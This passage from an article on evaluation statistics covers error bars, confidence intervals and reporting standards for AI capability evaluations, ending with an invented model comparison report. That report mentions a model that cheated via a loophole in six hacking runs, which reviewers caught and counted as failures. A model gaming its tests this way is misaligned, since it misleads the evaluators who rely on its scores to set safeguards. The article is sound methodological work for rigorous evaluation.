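| 10 | 3.1 | 1.4 |
| 40 | 4.3 | 0.6 |

With five runs, the range from worst to best happens to be about as wide as the confidence interval, but with 40 runs it is nearly seven times as wide. The best run still matters when attackers can retry, so an evaluator with only ten runs can plot them all.

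Bolding the top score makes a one-point lead look as certain as a 30-point lead. Arawjo's software, evalstats, instead groups models into bands that mark statistical ties. This is an improvement, but a chart that places each model in a single band can hide some results, because model A may be tied with B, and B with C, even though A is significantly better than C.

Readers are tempted to treat the ends of an error bar, whatever its length, as a sharp boundary between possible and impossible values. Arawjo describes experiments by Correll and Gleicher in which people drew more accurate conclusions from bars that faded out gradually. Arawjo's own bars are solid across the 95% interval, then fade through the 99% and 99.9% intervals. For three successes in ten, with Wilson intervals, the solid part would run from 11% to 60%, and the upper end would fade through 68% (the 99% limit) to 75% (the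 99.9% limit).

If a report compares two models, its main chart should show the difference between them as one interval, on a scale with lines at zero and at the margin. The reader can then see at once which of the four outcomes described earlier applies. With a separate fading bar for each model, the reader still has to judge the difference by eye.

### Uncertainty in published results

Arawjo looked at recent charts from several organisations and found that those with error bars almost always used standard errors, often without saying so. Google DeepMind reported its mathematics system's accuracy plus or minus a standard error. Epoch AI labelled the bars on its interactive chart as standard errors in only two views, and Scale AI called the figures on its leaderboard a "range". The only exception he found was METR's time-horizon chart, which has labelled 95% intervals, though the bars are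 faint and easy to miss.

Anthropic labelled the error bars on some recent results as computed by "bootstrap sampling within problems". Arawjo objects that this doesn't tell readers whether the bars are standard errors or confidence intervals, or at what confidence level. The phrase "within problems" may matter even more, because if Anthropic resampled only the answers to each problem and kept the problems fixed, the bars leave out the variation between tasks. In the earlier example of 40 tasks with ten runs each, leaving out that variation would reduce the standard error from 5.3 points to 1.7.

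These are mostly charts of general ability. AISI's May 2026 post on cyber capability is closer to a dangerous-capability report, and it meets about half of the list. AISI gives completions out of ten for Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, states the token budgets, and notes that the Mythos results come from a newer checkpoint. It also acknowledges that its simple scaffold and token limit understate what the models can do. But it gives no interval for six successes in ten or three in ten, no interval for the difference, and no margin. It writes that both models "significantly outperformed" its earlier trend but reports no significance test.

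The post also contains two charts whose shaded bands mean different things. The bands on the time-horizon chart show the central 50% and 95% of bootstrap results, while the band on the chart of The Last Ones runs from the worst result to the best. AISI labels both correctly, but a reader who has just read one chart could easily misread the other.

The post's explanation of Claude Sonnet 4.5's 16-minute time horizon is a good model for other evaluators. In one sentence, AISI gives the success rate, the test setup, the token budget and the kind of tasks to which the figure applies. If the sentence also included an interval for the 16 minutes, readers would have nearly everything they need to interpret the number.

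### Guidance from governments and researchers

The most detailed reporting standard is STREAM, which McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) proposed in *STREAM (ChemBio)* after consulting 23 experts from government, companies, universities and civil society. It has 28 criteria for reporting benchmarks of chemical and biological capability. Most criteria give half a point for meeting a minimum requirement and a full point for additional detail. For example, the minimum includes stating the number of test items, and if the model took only part of a test, full credit also requires explaining how the evaluator chose those items.

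The Canadian AI Safety Institute's guidance, *What information should AI evaluators share?*, published on the website of Canada's industry department (ISED), is shorter and broader. It proposes a minimum set of disclosures for all kinds of evaluations, including the evaluator's conflicts of interest. It also proposes confidence intervals for "almost all evaluations".

The table compares both with Anthropic's 2024 advice. All three are voluntary, so "required" means only that a report must include the item to comply with STREAM.

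| Item | McCaslin and colleagues | ISED | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of tasks | Required | Part of a detailed description of the dataset | Advised as part of planning |
| Number of runs | Required | No specific item | Repeated answers advised |
| Uncertainty of each score | Required | Proposed minimum | Advised |
| Difference with its own interval | No item | No item | Advised, with the correlation |
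| Margin for comparability | No item | No item | No item |
| Thresholds or conclusions fixed in advance | Must say whether they were, for full credit | No item | No item |
| Model version and safeguards or settings | Required | Proposed minimum | No item |

A report could satisfy STREAM or the Canadian guidance and still call two models comparable without giving a confidence interval for the difference between them or stating how large a difference would still count as comparable. For example, if a company tested only an earlier version of the model it released, full credit under STREAM requires an estimate of how much the two versions differ in capability. McCaslin and colleagues accept a brief qualitative description because there is no established method for making this estimate. But calling the released version "similar" is a claim of comparability and should meet the same standard as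 any other such claim.

STREAM's total score is also a poor guide to statistical quality. Once the alternatives that don't apply are removed, 20 or more criteria remain, each worth one point. A report that omitted both the number of runs and every measure of uncertainty would lose only one point. Anyone using STREAM to judge a comparison should check the criterion on runs and uncertainty separately.

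Another of its criteria covers which scores would indicate that a dangerous capability is present or absent, and whether the evaluator chose them beforehand. In its example, a score below 60% would be strong evidence that a model lacks expert-level skill at solving laboratory problems. But on a 48-question test, a model with a true accuracy of 65% would score below 60% about one time in five. The evaluator should therefore compare the threshold with the upper end of the confidence interval. A true accuracy of 60% could be excluded with 95% confidence only if the model got no more than 22 of the 48 questions right.

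The Canadian post's numerical example repeats a mistake described earlier. A model that answers 83 of 100 questions correctly has a 95% interval of 74% to 89%, which matches the Wilson method, although the post doesn't name it. The post then suggests that if another model scores 87 and the intervals overlap, there may be no statistical reason to think it better. That conclusion is right for 83 and 87, because a four-question lead on the same 100 questions can't be significant. But the intervals for 83 and 93 also overlap, and that difference can be significant. If the models disagreed on 14 questions and the second model got 12 of those right, the p-value would be 0.013.

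The US draft guidance, NIST's AI 800-2, covers automated benchmark evaluations of language models and agents. NIST announced it in January 2026 in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* and invited comments until the end of March. Its practices are voluntary and preliminary, and one of its three parts covers analysing and reporting results. Arawjo notes that both NIST and the Canadian institute ask for confidence intervals without recommending methods for small samples. An evaluator who applied the textbook formula to ten runs would comply with both and still publish a poor interval.

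A companion document, AI 800-3, sets out the statistical model mentioned earlier, which NIST uses to estimate "generalized accuracy", meaning accuracy on the wider population of questions like those in a benchmark. It also estimates how difficult each question is and how much each source contributes to the variation. Reporting these figures would let readers judge whether more questions or more runs would help. NIST tested the method on 22 language models using three sets of questions, GPQA-Diamond, BIG-Bench Hard and Global-MMLU Lite, so its performance on ten long network attacks has yet to be shown.

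In July 2026, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose members include Canada, the EU, the UK and the US, published *Best Practice*, a guide for outside evaluators. It advises them to define what they are measuring before they start, check automated grades against human ones, and record every change to the test procedure and how it affected the results. The guide does not cover how to interpret results. For the problems specific to agentic tests, it recommends other sources, including NIST's draft and METR's example protocol.

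The International Network says that grading should always be the same for both models, but that prompts and settings may differ if the aim is to find out the most each model can do, since a prompt that suits one model may hold another back. A report's section on test conditions should therefore state whether it compares the models under identical conditions or with the prompts and settings that work best for each.

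### Three objections to full reporting

Most of the list adds almost nothing to a company's costs, because an evaluator who has done the runs already knows how many there were and can calculate the intervals in minutes. McCaslin and colleagues found that a few sentences were enough to meet many of their criteria, and they provide a three-page template. Reading transcripts, having experts check a grader and repeating tests under other conditions are expensive, but they belong to the evaluation more than to the report. An evaluator who hasn't done them can say so in the report. ISED adds that the amount of disclosure should be proportionate to a system's risk and potential impact.

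Secrecy is a stronger objection, because a published set of weapons questions could help someone build a weapon, and future models might learn the answers in training. But a company can publish counts, intervals and margins without revealing any questions, and a task-by-task table can number the tasks 1 to 60 without describing them. STREAM allows a company to give sensitive details to an independent body, such as an AI safety institute, and publish that body's statement about them. ISED similarly distinguishes between what evaluators should tell the public, trusted bodies and the developer.

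Even a score published without other details can be hazardous. If models were publicly and precisely ranked by their ability to help with a biological weapon, an attacker would know which one to use. In such cases, the evaluator could publish the method, the sample sizes and whether the result met the margin, and send the scores only to the independent body. Readers would have to trust that body, so it should recalculate the intervals from the raw results, not just confirm that it received them.

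The third objection is that a wide interval gives decision-makers an excuse to wait. A company that doesn't want to add safeguards can indeed point to an interval that includes zero and ask for more data, and a regulator can do the same to avoid a difficult decision. But leaving out the interval wouldn't strengthen the evidence, and would make it easier to act confidently on a result that was due to chance.

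Evaluators can make delaying a decision harder to justify by reporting what happens in the meantime and what would settle the question. For the comparison of two successes with three, a report could state that the stricter safeguards apply until further notice, and that testing whether one model is no more than 10 points better on this attack would take about 260 runs of each. The decision-maker must then choose between paying for the runs and keeping the safeguards. McCaslin and colleagues also ask companies to state how long they allowed for interpreting the results before release, which would expose decisions made too quickly.

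### A half-page report

In this invented example, a company wants to give a new model, A, the same safeguards as an older model, B.

> Under the planned scoring rule, A leads B by less than the 10-point margin. This result depends on six runs in which A cheated by using a loophole, so we will keep the stricter safeguards on A until we have repeated those runs with the loophole closed. On 2 March, before the first run, we sent an outside reviewer our claim that A is no more capable than B, along with the margin, the scoring rule and the analysis. We chose 60 hacking tasks at random from a private set of 200, each on a separate system, and planned five runs of each model per task. This gave about 80% power if the models were equally capable.

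| | Model A | Model B | A minus B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Successful runs | 126 of 300 | 117 of 300 | 9 |
| Pass rate | 42% | 39% | 3 points |
| 95% interval | 33% to 51% | 30% to 48% | −3.5 to 9.5 points |
| 90% interval, for the margin | – | – | −2.4 to 8.4 points |

> We calculated the intervals from each task's average score and paired the two models' scores by task (correlation 0.75). The intervals cover variation between runs and between tasks of this kind, but not errors from the test conditions. We tested the release version of each model with safeguards off, the same scaffold and hardware, and a limit of 50 million tokens per run. Both models' scores were still rising at that limit, so the finding may not hold for larger budgets. We repeated four runs of A and three of B after server failures and excluded no others. Two reviewers read every successful transcript and found six runs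 in which A had cheated and none in which B had. We counted these six as failures, as planned. Counting them as successes would give A a lead of 5 points and raise the upper end of the 90% interval to 10.4 points, outside the margin. We added nothing to the analysis after seeing the results.

A press release with room for only one sentence on this result could say, "A solved 42% of runs and B 39%, but we can't yet rule out a lead of 10 points or more, so A keeps the stricter safeguards." This is better than "A performs comparably to B," which would leave out the disputed runs and the margin.
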